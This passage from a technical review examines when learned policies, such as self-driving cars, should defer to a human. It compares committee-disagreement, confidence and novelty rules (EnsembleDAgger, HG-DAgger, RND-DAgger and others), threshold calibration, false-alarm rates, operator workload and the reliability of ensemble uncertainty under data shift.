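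Unlike mud on a camera, such questions come in large groups, so a density score may not screen them out. They are not noisy, because a person can answer them reliably, but the model cannot learn from the answers.

A committee gave mixed results in learning from human preferences, too. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and trained a committee to predict their choices. The system requested comparisons of the pairs on which the members' predictions varied most. In some tasks this performed worse than choosing pairs at random. The clips came from an agent that was still learning, so the pairs the committee disagreed on may not have been the ones that mattered for the behaviour the researchers wanted.

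### What changes when the request is for help

With a label budget, only the top-ranked examples matter. In each CIFAR-10 round, Beluch and colleagues selected 2,000 images from a random subset of 20,000. Missing a misclassified image among the other 18,000 did no harm, but a deferral rule has to catch each mistake as it comes up. The natural measure of a deferral rule is the share of errors it sends to a person for a given number of calls, and the number of labels saved is a poor guide to that share.

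The questions in the study by Karamcheti and colleagues were a waste of labels in training, but they would be excellent cases for a system in use to defer, since the model cannot answer them and a person can.

A deferral rule must drop density weighting for the same reason. Density weighting lowers the score of unusual inputs, so the car would keep driving with mud on its camera. Low density should, if anything, be another reason to call a person.

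The findings about how to build a committee are more likely to carry over. Different starting weights made the members' votes more informative, and committees gave better-calibrated probabilities when data were scarce. Both results should help any rule that uses the committee's output. But Beluch and colleagues measured calibration on test images from the same data sets as the training images, so the calibration result does not cover roads unlike those in the demonstrations.

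Disagreement is also less useful for deciding when to defer than for deciding which labels to request. The entropy of the committee's average prediction is never lower than the mutual information, so a rule that defers whenever that entropy exceeds 0.4 bits will catch every scene that the same threshold on mutual information would catch. The only possible benefit of using disagreement instead is fewer calls to the person, because it leaves out scenes like the delivery van, where the members are uncertain in the same way.

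Rules based on confidence, disagreement or novelty all fail to flag the school bus with its stop arm out. If such scenes make up 5% of driving and engineers send 100 randomly chosen scenes to a person for review, the chance that none of them contains the error is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The review comes too late to stop the car from passing the bus, but it can reveal the mistake.

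## Deferral rules for policies that act step by step

A self-driving car receives its inputs one at a time, so it has to choose whether to defer before it receives the next scene, which may be harder. It also needs a rule for taking control back. Researchers have mostly designed such rules for training, when an expert is already present and every takeover adds labelled data. The same rule can run after training if it doesn't require knowing what the expert would do.

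### Confidence and distance together

Confidence-Based Autonomy is an early rule of this kind, and it uses no committee. Chernova and Veloso (2009), in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, let a learner act only if the current state passes two tests:

- The nearest demonstrated state is close enough. The limit is three times the average distance between a demonstrated state and its nearest neighbour.
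- The classifier's confidence in its chosen action is above a threshold, which they compute separately for each decision boundary.

If either test fails, the learner pauses and requests a demonstration. While it waits, it keeps reading its sensors and resumes if the scene changes enough to pass both tests. Confidence alone would not be enough, because a classifier can assign high confidence where it has no data. If the training points form a ring, for example, many classifiers assign their highest confidence to the empty centre.

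Chernova and Veloso set each confidence threshold by running the classifier on held-out demonstrations and averaging its confidence in its wrong answers. Because the threshold is an average, some errors will not trigger a request. For example, if three errors had confidences of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the threshold would be 0.67, and an error made with 0.9 confidence would exceed it.

They tested the method on a simulated highway. The learner's car travels at a fixed 60 mph among slower cars and can only keep its lane or move one lane to the left or right. The last column gives the share of a test drive that the car spent in contact with another car:

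| Who chooses the demonstrations | Demonstrations used | Time in collision |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, without feedback from the learner | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| Learner, one fixed confidence threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| Learner, separate thresholds | 504 | 1.9% |
| Teacher, correcting mistakes afterwards | 547 | 0% |
| Learner with separate thresholds, plus corrections | 703 | 0% |

With separate thresholds, the learner needed the fewest demonstrations, but it still hit other cars after it had stopped deferring to the teacher. These collisions were high-confidence mistakes on familiar-looking roads, like the one with the school bus, and only the teacher's corrections removed them. Using corrections alone took fewer demonstrations than the combined method but led to more collisions during training, 278 compared with 188. The only teacher was one of the two researchers, so the figures may not hold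 for other teachers.

### Choosing questions without a sample of the road ahead

Confidence-Based Autonomy considers states as the learner encounters them. Query by committee could select more useful ones, but it needs unlabelled inputs from the relevant distribution. These are usually easy to collect for an image classifier. An imitation learner doesn't have them, because the relevant states are those the expert would visit. To find the state the expert would reach at step 50, the learner needs the expert's action at each of the 49 previous steps, and those are the queries it is trying to avoid.

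Judah, Fern and Dietterich, in *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning*, get around this with a simulator. Their algorithm, RAIL, works as follows:

1. Run any starting policy in the simulator and collect the states it reaches.
2. Let an ordinary active learner choose which of these states the expert should label, and train a new policy on the answers.
3. Run the new policy, collect its states and return to step 2, for T rounds in all, where T is the number of steps in an episode.

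The learner can sample starting states without the expert's help, so it can learn the first action in the first round. Once its policy matches the expert for t steps, it reaches the expert's states at step t + 1 and can learn from them in the next round. If the error rate in every round is at most ε on the previous policy's states, the policy agrees with the expert over the first t steps with probability at least 1 − tTε. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the final policy loses at most T³ε in total reward.

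That bound is T times worse than the T²ε for behaviour cloning, but active learning can make a much smaller ε practical. Suppose T = 100 and the policy may lose at most 1 of 100 possible reward points. Cloning then needs an error rate of 10⁻⁴ and RAIL needs 10⁻⁶. In favourable cases, the number of labels grows with 1/ε for passive learning and with log(1/ε) for active learning. Ignoring constants and a factor of T that both share, this gives 10,000 for cloning and about 14 for RAIL.

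*Active Imitation Learning* (Judah, Fern and colleagues, 2014) gives a practical method that uses a committee to choose which states the expert should label. The method trains five policies by bagging, runs each in the simulator and pools the states they visit. It then requests a label for the state with the highest product of vote entropy, which measures the committee's disagreement, and density. It repeats these steps after every answer. In cart-pole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, this method reached the best possible performance after 30 to 35 queries. Labelling the states along the expert's own path took about 100 queries to come close. Confidence-Based Autonomy also learned quickly, but its confidence rose too early, so it stopped requesting labels and its performance levelled off lower.

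Query by committee did badly on cart-pole and on bicycle balancing when it sampled uniformly from all the states the simulator could represent. Almost all its bicycle queries were about bicycles that had fallen or could no longer recover. On a driving task, where a label for almost any state was useful, uniform sampling did about as well as the full method.

The bicycle result also matters for deferral, because a useful signal has to rise before a fall becomes inevitable. Committee members may disagree sharply about how to steer a bicycle that is certain to fall, but deferring to the expert at that point doesn't help, because the expert can't save it either.

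### EnsembleDAgger line by line

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, use a committee to decide who acts while DAgger collects its data. They want the policy to act as often as possible without reaching a failure. At each time step, the rule works as follows:

1. Feed the observation to every member and compute the mean ā and the variance σ² of their actions.
2. Get the expert's action a* for the same observation.
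3. Compute the discrepancy, ‖ā − a*‖², which is the squared distance between the committee's mean action and the expert's.
4. Take the variance σ² as the doubt.
5. If the discrepancy is at most τ and the doubt is at most χ, carry out ā.
6. Otherwise, carry out a*.

Suppose four members propose steering angles of 2, 3, 3 and 4 degrees. Their mean is 3 and their variance is 0.5. If the expert chooses 5 degrees, the discrepancy is (5 − 3)² = 4. With χ = 1 and τ = 2, the committee passes the doubt rule but fails the discrepancy rule, so the car steers the expert's 5 degrees. If the expert had chosen 4 degrees, the discrepancy would have been 1 and the car would have steered the committee's mean of 3 degrees.

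The doubt rule needs only the committee, but the discrepancy rule compares the policy's action with the expert's. A deployed car can't use the discrepancy rule, because a system that had the expert's action could simply carry it out. The comparison is useful in training, where the policy's small deviations lead to new states worth labelling and τ limits how large the deviations can be. Menda and colleagues suggest that the combined rule saves queries, since it has to compare actions only when doubt is low, but the expert still supplies an action at every step because the expert has to act when doubt is high.

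Menda and colleagues' case for the doubt rule assumes that experts keep away from danger, so states unlike the demonstrations are more likely to be close to a failure. They acknowledge that this does not hold where the expert often has to pass close to danger, as on a narrow bridge.

Their first experiment used a committee of ten networks and a simulated pendulum that a motor has to hold upright. Before each round, they adjusted χ and τ so that each rule alone would let the policy act in the same share of possible states. The doubt rule let the policy act mostly near the labelled states. The discrepancy rule let it act in more scattered states, because the committee's mean action happened to match the expert's in places where it had no data, some of them dangerous. The policy trained under the doubt rule could balance the pendulum alone from a much larger set of starting positions.

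Menda and colleagues then fixed the thresholds in advance and repeated a six-round experiment 30 times. Under the doubt rule, the pendulum never left the region from which the expert could recover it, but both settings of the discrepancy rule produced failures. If the 180 trajectories were independent, zero failures would still be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1.7%.

The second task was HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six joint motors. They used five networks and scored the policy alone and the policy together with the expert, at five values of each threshold. For the same loss in the joint score, training with the doubt rule produced a better policy than training with the discrepancy rule. Combining the rules always improved the joint score, because the policy acted less often. It also slightly improved the score of the policy alone at one of the five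 settings.

Doubt, which depends only on the committee, beat discrepancy, which uses the expert's actual choice, but these experiments mainly measured which rule collects better training data. If the aim is to catch a mistake at the current step, discrepancy is the size of that mistake, and doubt is at best a substitute for it.

### What starts a takeover and what ends it

*Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2016) introduces SafeDAgger, which trains a second network, called the safety policy, to predict whether the learner's action would be far from the expert's. The safety policy uses this prediction to switch control between the learner and the expert without querying the expert. In simulated driving, this method made fewer queries and trained the learner more efficiently. But the safety policy is also learned, so it too may be wrong on an unfamiliar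 road.

A single threshold can also make control switch rapidly between the policy and the person. Suppose the gap between the two actions is 1.9, 2.1, 1.8, 2.2, 1.9 and 2.3 over six steps. With a threshold of 2, the person takes over three times, for one step each time. LazyDAgger, which Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues published in 2021, uses a lower threshold for returning control than for requesting help. If control returns only when the gap falls below 1, the same sequence causes one takeover.

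In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) let the person decide both when to take over and when to hand back control. They argue that people control a vehicle badly when the system keeps switching between their commands and the policy's, because the vehicle seems to respond late and they overcorrect. On their test car, the driver took over by turning the steering wheel and handed back control by pressing a button. The resulting policy had no collisions and never left the road on five layouts of simulated obstacles, while the DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once. They warn that this is too little data for a firm conclusion.

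*Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation* (Biré, Kobanda and colleagues, 2024) introduces RND-DAgger, which hands control to an expert when a state's novelty, scored by random network distillation, exceeds a threshold. The policy regains control only after the score has stayed below the threshold for W consecutive steps. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) combines novelty with an estimate of risk and adjusts its thresholds to keep the person's help within a set limit.

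| Method | What starts a takeover | What ends it | When the expert is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | A network predicts a large gap between the two actions | The predicted gap is small again | When called |
| EnsembleDAgger | Doubt or discrepancy is above its threshold | Both are below their thresholds | At every step |
| HG-DAgger | The person decides | The person decides | Watching throughout |
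| LazyDAgger | A network predicts a gap above the upper threshold | The gap falls below a lower threshold | When called |
| *ThriftyDAgger* | Novelty or risk is above its threshold | The action gap and the risk are both low | When called, within a budget |
| RND-DAgger | Novelty is above its threshold | Novelty stays below it for W steps | When called |

Biré and colleagues compared several of these methods on a racing game, HalfCheetah and a maze, with programs as experts. The three figures in each cell follow that order:

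| Method | Takeovers | Expert time in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| LazyDAgger, simplified | 3,437 / 312 / 1,238 | Not given |
| EnsembleDAgger | 2,785 / 1,452 / 2,871 | 52.3 / 11.8 / 85.7 |
| EnsembleDAgger with a minimum takeover | 77 / 315 / 2,034 | 30.4 / 7.4 / 80.2 |
| RND-DAgger | 368 / 708 / 1,214 | 27.8 / 6.6 / 27.0 |

On the race track and HalfCheetah, RND-DAgger used roughly half as much of the expert's time as EnsembleDAgger and reached similar final performance. In the maze, it used roughly a third as much and reached the goal in 72% of trials, compared with 63% for EnsembleDAgger.

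Much of the difference in these results comes from the rule for returning control, so they are weaker evidence about novelty and disagreement than they seem. When Biré and colleagues gave EnsembleDAgger the same minimum takeover time as RND-DAgger, its success in the maze rose to 71%. When they removed the minimum from RND-DAgger on HalfCheetah, takeovers rose from 708 to 1,985, more than EnsembleDAgger's 1,452. But a minimum can also leave the expert in control for too long. With it, EnsembleDAgger had only 77 takeovers on the race track because the expert drove almost all the time.

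The discrepancy rule also takes up the expert's time, because it requires an action from the expert even while the policy is in control. A committee that used only the doubt rule would not need these extra actions, but the comparison does not include such a committee. The best doubt threshold for EnsembleDAgger on HalfCheetah was zero times the average training score. Taken literally, that setting would call the expert at every step, so it isn't clear how much disagreement contributed to the result.

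Biré and colleagues also tested the racing game with a human player. RND-DAgger matched HG-DAgger with a similar number of demonstrations but took much less of the player's time, because the player didn't have to watch the car between calls for help and the game could run faster than normal.

### Setting the threshold

The simplest way to set the threshold is to take a quantile of the scores on held-out data. A threshold at the 99th percentile would defer 1% of similar steps. Biré and colleagues report that SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger mark about 20% of the initial data as unsafe, while their own method uses a multiple of the average training score, with 2 working best on all three tasks. But a committee's scores on its own training data are usually too low because its members have fitted the same answers, so a threshold based on them will cause more calls for help than expected. A quantile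 also sets only how often the car calls for help on familiar roads, not how many mistakes those calls catch.

Kelly and colleagues learn the threshold from human drivers' takeovers. At each takeover, they record the committee's doubt, which is the Euclidean norm of the variances of its outputs. The threshold is the average doubt over the last quarter of the takeovers, when the policy most resembles its final version.

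To check it, they started the trained policy in simulated states on either side of the threshold, all close to an obstacle. The policy had 0.6 collisions per kilometre from the low-doubt states and 7.5 from the high-doubt states. It left the road 0.6 times per kilometre from the low-doubt states and 12.1 times from the high-doubt states. Doubt therefore separated safer states from more dangerous ones even among similar scenes, which is some of the most direct evidence that a committee's disagreement can guide deferral.

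But Kelly and colleagues used the threshold only to evaluate the policy, and left its use in switching control to future work. Using the average doubt at takeovers to decide when to switch control is also risky. If doubt at the takeovers is spread evenly around its mean, it was below the threshold in half of the scenes where the driver stepped in, and the car would have kept driving itself. Drivers also react late, so doubt when they take over may be higher than it was when help was first needed.

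Under a budget, engineers set the threshold according to the number of calls that people can answer. If the staff can handle one call per 1,000 steps, the threshold is the 99.9th percentile of recent scores. Scores rise in heavy snow, and if engineers keep recalculating the threshold to stay within the budget, it rises too. The car then keeps driving in scenes where the clear-day threshold would have made it defer.

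Conformal calibration sets the threshold at the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of n held-out scores, which is the 95th when n = 99 and α = 0.05. This guarantees that a new score exceeds the threshold with probability at most α, or 5% in this example, as long as the old and new scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely.

If the held-out scores come from safe driving, the threshold limits false alarms but not missed errors. To limit missed errors, engineers can collect 99 scores from scenes where the policy was wrong and defer whenever a new score reaches the fifth smallest of them. The policy then fails to defer on a new error from the same source with probability at most 5%. A new kind of road can break either guarantee, because its scores are no longer exchangeable with the old ones.

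### False alarms add up over an episode

A threshold that looks strict for one step can be far too loose for a whole drive. Suppose each step of safe driving has a 1% chance of a false alarm, and an episode has 200 independent steps. The chance of at least one false call is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.866,

so about 87% of safe episodes include one, and the average is two per episode. At ten decisions a second, 200 steps take only 20 seconds. To keep false calls to 5% of episodes, the rate per step has to be 1 − 0.95^(1/200), or about 0.026%, which is one step in 3,900.

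Real scores depend on one another, since a shadow that makes the committee disagree in one frame usually does so in the next. If the scores moved in blocks of ten identical steps, an episode would contain 20 independent blocks and the chance of a false call would be 18%. The average number of false-alarm steps would still be two, but they would come in longer, rarer runs. Engineers can avoid guessing how the scores are related by recording the highest score in each of 99 safe episodes and setting the threshold at the 95th smallest of these. If the next safe episode is exchangeable with those, the chance that it contains a false call is at most 5%, however the scores within it depend on one another.

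The policy can also wait for two high scores in a row before calling a person. With independent steps and a 1% rate, this reduces the chance of a false call from 87% to about 2%. But it delays every real call by at least one step, and it helps much less when a single shadow raises both scores.

Frequent false alarms may well also lead an operator to start dismissing calls without looking. Suppose one episode in 100 contains a real hazard that causes a single call. At the 1% false-alarm rate, the 100 episodes produce about 200 false-alarm steps. If each of those steps produces its own call, only about one call in 200 is real.

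### Disagreement about actions does not measure stakes

The cost rule used the same cost C for every error, but on a road C depends on the scene. With c = 1 and h = 0.01, a car in an empty car park, where C might be 5, should ask only if its chance of error exceeds 0.21. Beside a school crossing, where C might be 500, it should ask if that chance exceeds 0.012. A committee can be equally divided in both places, and its variance can even be lower where an error would be more serious. If the members propose steering angles of −3 and +3 degrees in the car park, the variance is 9. If they propose −0.5 and +0.5 degrees beside a cyclist, the variance is only 0.25, although one of those angles may steer the car into the cyclist.

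Each committee member can instead estimate the probability that the drive will fail if the car takes the proposed action. If four members agree to carry on but predict failure probabilities of 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.30, the average is 0.085. With C = 50, that is well above the earlier threshold of 0.03, so the car should ask, even though the members chose the same action. The risk estimate in *ThriftyDAgger* serves the same purpose by flagging states in which the task is unlikely to succeed.

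An ensemble that predicts risk needs examples of failure. If the recorded drives contain no crashes, every member can fit the data by predicting no risk anywhere. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) studied agents trained on a limited number of game levels. In the platform game CoinRun, averaging an ensemble did not significantly reduce catastrophes on new levels. The ensemble's uncertainty did help predict whether a catastrophe would occur within a few steps, and a policy needs that prediction to decide when to call for help.

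*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) uses a committee to predict rewards. The agent sees a handwritten digit and receives a reward of 1 for naming it correctly and 0 otherwise. It can also choose an eleventh action, "ask for help", which always gives a reward of 0.25. After training, the agent sees pictures of clothing or letters, for which no digit is correct.

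All the reward networks predict a reward of 0.25 for asking for help, because that reward has never varied. Their predictions differ for answering with a digit when the picture shows a boot. If five networks predict 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.1 and 0 for answering "7", the average is 0.5, so an agent that relies on the average will answer. An agent that plans for the worst of the five expects 0 and asks for help. Mohammedalamen and colleagues use a version of this idea in which they repeatedly draw N reward networks and improve the policy on the k on which it does worst.

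With one reward network, the agent asked for help on fewer than 2% of the clothing pictures. When it planned for the worst of 20 networks on each picture, it asked for help on 89% of the clothing pictures and 68% of the letters, but 2% of ordinary digits. Many of the letters it answered without asking looked like digits, such as "o" and "s". When one policy had to cover all the clothing pictures, it asked for help on only 29% of them, because the worst network for the whole set is often not the worst for a particular picture.

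The results show that disagreement about rewards can produce requests for help without a rule for when to ask. However, the method used 2,000 networks, and the strongest result requires separate planning for each new picture. The help action also had a known, constant reward, whereas the reward for a car calling an operator varies with the traffic and the operator's workload.

### Training a policy to defer

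All the rules so far compare a score with a threshold. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, instead train a classifier with "defer" as an extra output. Let q_y be the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, and q_d the probability that it gives to deferring. The loss on one training example is

−log q_y − log q_d if the expert was right, and −log q_y if the expert was wrong.

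Suppose that for some input, label y is correct with probability η_y and the expert is right with probability e. The expected loss is lowest when the output for each label is η_y/(1 + e) and the output for deferring is e/(1 + e). The classifier therefore defers when e exceeds the highest η_y. This is the cost rule for a free call, p > h, since h = 1 − e and p is one minus the highest η_y.

For example, suppose braking is correct with probability 0.7 and carrying on with probability 0.3. If the expert is right 90% of the time, the classifier's outputs are 0.37 for braking, 0.16 for carrying on and 0.47 for deferring, so it defers. If the expert is right only 60% of the time, the outputs are 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38, so it brakes. A committee's disagreement would be the same for both experts. Training on the expert's record lets the classifier learn, for instance, that a remote operator is little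 help in fog.

This approach fits imitation learning badly. In behaviour cloning, the correct label is whatever the expert did, so the expert is right by definition and e = 1. Training therefore never favours the classifier's own answer over deferring. The approach needs a separate measure of correctness, such as the outcome of the drive, or at least a penalty for each call to the expert. The classifier also learns only from the inputs in its training data. If those include no unlit traffic signals, nothing in the loss raises the defer output when the policy meets one.

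### Delay and the operator's workload

A request for help must come early enough for the person to act on it. If a person needs four seconds to understand the scene, a vehicle moving at 15 metres per second travels 60 metres before they take control. Many published tests leave out this delay. Chernova and Veloso assumed that the learner could pause, and their simulator stopped during each request. Biré and colleagues acknowledge that RND-DAgger needs the expert to take over immediately, which may be impossible or dangerous in a real-time setting. They suggest alerting the expert in advance. Kelly and colleagues consider their method unsuitable where a person can't quickly recognise and react to danger.

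A committee can score the current image, but the car needs a prediction of the disagreement at the time the person will be ready. An engineer could run a model of the road forward and score the predicted states, but this may miss whatever the model fails to predict. Slowing down or stopping while waiting is more reliable, though blocking the lane increases c.

The waiting time also depends on how many cars share an operator. At the stricter rate of one false alarm in 3,900 steps, a car making ten decisions a second calls every six and a half minutes. If each call takes 30 seconds, 13 cars produce enough false alarms to keep one operator busy all the time. Waits become long well before that point. In the simplest model of a queue, with one operator and random calls from a large fleet,

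average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × average length of a call,

where ρ is the share of time the operator is busy. At ρ = 0.5, the average wait is 30 seconds. At ρ = 0.9, it is four and a half minutes.

Chernova and Veloso applied their rule to several robots that shared one teacher, which is practical when a robot can safely stand still until the teacher is free. Cars in traffic have less time, and many of them may ask for help at once, as in the San Francisco power cut. If staffing is based on average demand, there will be too few people available when the cars are most likely to really need help.

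## How well disagreement marks errors when the data shift

More operators help only if the calls they answer concern real mistakes. In heavy snow or a power cut, the car's camera records scenes unlike those in the demonstrations, and a disagreement score that ranked errors well on ordinary roads may stop doing so. Most of the evidence comes from classifiers that judge single inputs. This is an easier case than driving because a wrong answer doesn't affect the next input.

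### Three tests on ten scenes

Suppose a network decides whether to brake in ten unfamiliar scenes and gets seven right. The confidences are invented:

| Scene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Decision | wrong | right | wrong | right | right | right | right | wrong | right | right |

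Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. One way to measure it is to group predictions of similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Scenes 1 to 5 have an average confidence of 0.58 and an accuracy of 0.60, a gap of 0.02. Scenes 6 to 10 have an average confidence of 0.946 and an accuracy of 0.80, a gap of 0.146. The expected calibration error, the average gap weighted by group size, is 0.083.

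The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures ranking instead. It is the chance that a randomly chosen error has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct prediction. The three errors and seven correct predictions in the ten scenes form 3 × 7 = 21 pairs. Among the errors, the network is less confident in scene 1 than in all seven correct scenes, less confident in scene 3 than in six, and less confident in scene 8 than in two. The error has the higher uncertainty score in 15 of the 21 pairs, so the AUROC is 15/21, or 0.71. A random score gives 0.5 on average and a perfect one gives 1.

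A referral curve plots accuracy on the cases the network keeps against the share it sends to a person, starting with those it is least confident about. With no referrals, accuracy is 70%. Referring three scenes raises it to 86%, but referring five lowers it to 80%, because the network had decided the two extra scenes correctly and still keeps its mistake in scene 8. Accuracy reaches 100% only after eight referrals.

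A network can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. If engineers moved every confidence halfway towards 1, the expected calibration error would rise from 0.083 to 0.18, but the AUROC and the referral curve would stay the same. A network that gave every scene a confidence of 0.7 would be perfectly calibrated on these ten scenes but useless for choosing which to refer. Calibration matters only when engineers take the threshold directly from the cost rule, but a threshold they choose from data still has to suit the new conditions.

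### Ten networks on distorted data

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested classifiers on data that differed more and more from the training set. They rotated handwritten digits and distorted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. They also randomized a growing share of the category values in records of clicks on online adverts.

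Their deep ensembles had ten members. The alternatives included a single network, dropout, and temperature scaling, which multiplies a single network's raw class scores by one constant, chosen to make confidence match accuracy on held-out familiar data. The table gives the expected calibration error at the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of the shifted versions of each data set:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Advert clicks |
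|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.057 / 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.057 / 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.041 / 0.097 / 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 / 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.031 / 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.055 / 0.113 / 0.149 |
| Dropout | 0.021 / 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.017 / 0.043 / 0.109 | 0.043 / 0.085 / 0.116 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.031 / 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.022 / 0.032 / 0.053 | 0.044 / 0.100 / 0.141 |

On the image data, the ensemble's advantage appears mainly under strong shift. At the lower quartile, dropout was slightly better calibrated on both image sets. At the upper quartile, the ensemble's error was about half that of the next best method on ImageNet and clearly the lowest on CIFAR-10. On the advert data, the ensemble was no better calibrated than a single network, although its predictions were better by most other measures at most levels of shift.

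Every method got worse as the shift increased, and good calibration on familiar data did not usually carry over to shifted data. On a quarter of the CIFAR-10 distortions, the ensemble's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points or more. Miscalibration this large is a serious problem for the cost rule. A car that estimated its chance of error at 2% would keep driving under the earlier threshold of 3%, but if it was overconfident by 11 points, the real chance would be 13%.

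Some of the other tests used data even less like the training data. Ovadia and colleagues gave networks trained on digits images of other characters, for which no digit is correct, and most of the networks were highly confident anyway. In a genomics test, classifiers trained on ten classes of bacteria received a mix of sequences from those classes and sixty unknown ones. Ensembles did best, but even when they were at least 90% confident, they were right less than 65% of the time.

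The ranking of methods was fairly consistent, except on the digits, where variational inference did best under shift. This method learns a probability distribution for each weight and was hard to train on larger problems. Ovadia and colleagues concluded that deep ensembles were the best choice on most measures and that five members gave most of the benefit. However, all these scores come from the ensemble's averaged prediction, so none of them measures disagreement separately.

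### A larger network of the same accuracy

A committee of ten has ten times as many weights as one member, so part of its advantage could come from size alone. Ovadia and colleagues checked this by doubling the number of filters in their single and dropout networks, and found no gain in accuracy or calibration under medium or strong shift. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) matched models by performance instead of size, and reached a much less favourable conclusion about ensembles.

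They started from the common claim that members disagree more on shifted inputs because the training data no longer constrain them there. For any prediction, let U = 1 − Σ_y P(y)², which is 0 when one class has all the probability. Then

U of the average prediction = average U of the members + variance of the members.

If two members give braking probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, their U values are 0.18 and 0.50, which average 0.34. The variance of their predictions, summed over both actions, is 0.08. Their average prediction gives braking a probability of 0.7, and its U is 0.42, the sum of 0.34 and 0.08.

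Abe and colleagues found that variance was higher on shifted images. But when they compared familiar and shifted images on which the members were equally uncertain on average, the variance was almost the same. Across ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, the remaining differences were a few percentage points or not statistically significant. Disagreement rose under shift because the members individually became less certain, so their own uncertainty already provided much of the warning.

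Exact Bayesian inference behaved differently in their tests, with higher variance on unfamiliar inputs even after they allowed for noise in the observations. This difference weakens the case that a deep ensemble approximates the random draws from the posterior that query by committee needs.

The second comparison is between the accuracy of ensembles and single networks under shift. A single network's accuracy on familiar images predicts its accuracy on shifted ones quite closely. Suppose single networks with 6% error on familiar images have 24% error on shifted ones, and those with 5% error have 21%. If an ensemble cuts the familiar error from 6% to 5% and the shifted error from 24% to 21%, it does no better than a single network with 5% familiar error. Its shifted error would have to be clearly below 21% to show that having several members gives extra protection against shift.

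Abe and colleagues fitted this relationship to 137 single networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet, and the ensembles fell on the same trend. The same held for the Brier score and for the log-likelihood, which depends on the probability given to the correct label. Committees that mixed architectures did no better, and neither did dropout. Ensembling small networks and widening a single network helped on mostly the same images. An ensemble of four small networks had nearly the same Brier score as one wide network, and their improvements over a single small network correlated at 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on shifted ones.

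The match in calibration is harder to assess. Abe and colleagues could not apply their method to the expected calibration error, the measure in the table from Ovadia and colleagues, because a single network's value on familiar images is a poor predictor of its value on shifted ones. They instead used the square root of the average squared calibration gap, and ensembles again followed the same trend as single networks. The two papers are compatible if doubling the filters did not produce a network as good as the ensemble.

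Ensembles still improve on their own members, and Abe and colleagues grant that training one network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward. Their result also leaves open whether, among images with the same average member uncertainty, the ones with more variance are more likely to be errors, which matters a lot for deferral. Their main comparisons measure prediction quality over whole data sets, so they do not settle which individual images a rule should refer to a person.

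### Estimating the error rate without labels

Engineers who move a self-driving car to a new city can easily collect images there, but labels cost money. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found a way to estimate a classifier's error rate in this situation without paying for labels. They trained the same network twice on the same data with different random seeds, ran both copies on unlabelled test images and counted how often the predictions differed. The share of differing predictions was close to the error rate.

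It is surprising that the rate at which two networks disagree can be close to their average error rate. If each network misclassifies 10% of images, the two could disagree on no images if they make identical mistakes, or on 20% if their mistakes never overlap. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, networks that differed only in their starting weights had an average error of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of images. Networks that also had separate training sets had an error of 33.6% and disagreed on 34.8%.

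Jiang and colleagues explain the match between disagreement and error rates through the calibration of a large committee's votes. The votes are calibrated if, among all the images on which a share q of the networks would vote to brake, braking is right on the same share q. On those images, two networks drawn at random disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). A random network wrongly carries on with probability q(1 − q) and wrongly brakes with the same probability, so its error rate is also 2q(1 − q), which is 0.32 at q = 0.8.

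The high-low game gave the same expression, which held there for every input because the members were fair draws from the posterior. Calibration is a weaker condition and guarantees it only on average over images with the same vote. Jiang and colleagues also proved that the gap between the disagreement rate and the error rate can't exceed the committee's calibration error, summed over the classes. The bound is loose. For networks that differed only in starting weights, the calibration error was 0.098 and the gap was 0.030.

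Suppose the car moves somewhere icy, and braking is now right on only 60% of the images where 80% of the networks vote for it. Two randomly chosen networks still disagree on 32% of those images, since the votes have not changed. But the networks' average error rate is now 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44, and we could not detect the difference from the unlabelled images.

Some real shifts weakened the match between disagreement and error much less. Jiang and colleagues trained pairs of networks on one kind of picture (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on the other three. With pre-trained networks, disagreement roughly matched error in all but three of the twelve combinations. The exceptions were networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs. Pre-training often improved the match, although the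 researchers had expected it to make both networks behave alike and so disagree too rarely.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the explanation is circular in practice. Checking whether the committee is calibrated on the new data requires labels, which one could use to measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues accept this caveat and add that calibration seems a safe assumption when the data have not shifted, but an estimate is least needed in that case.

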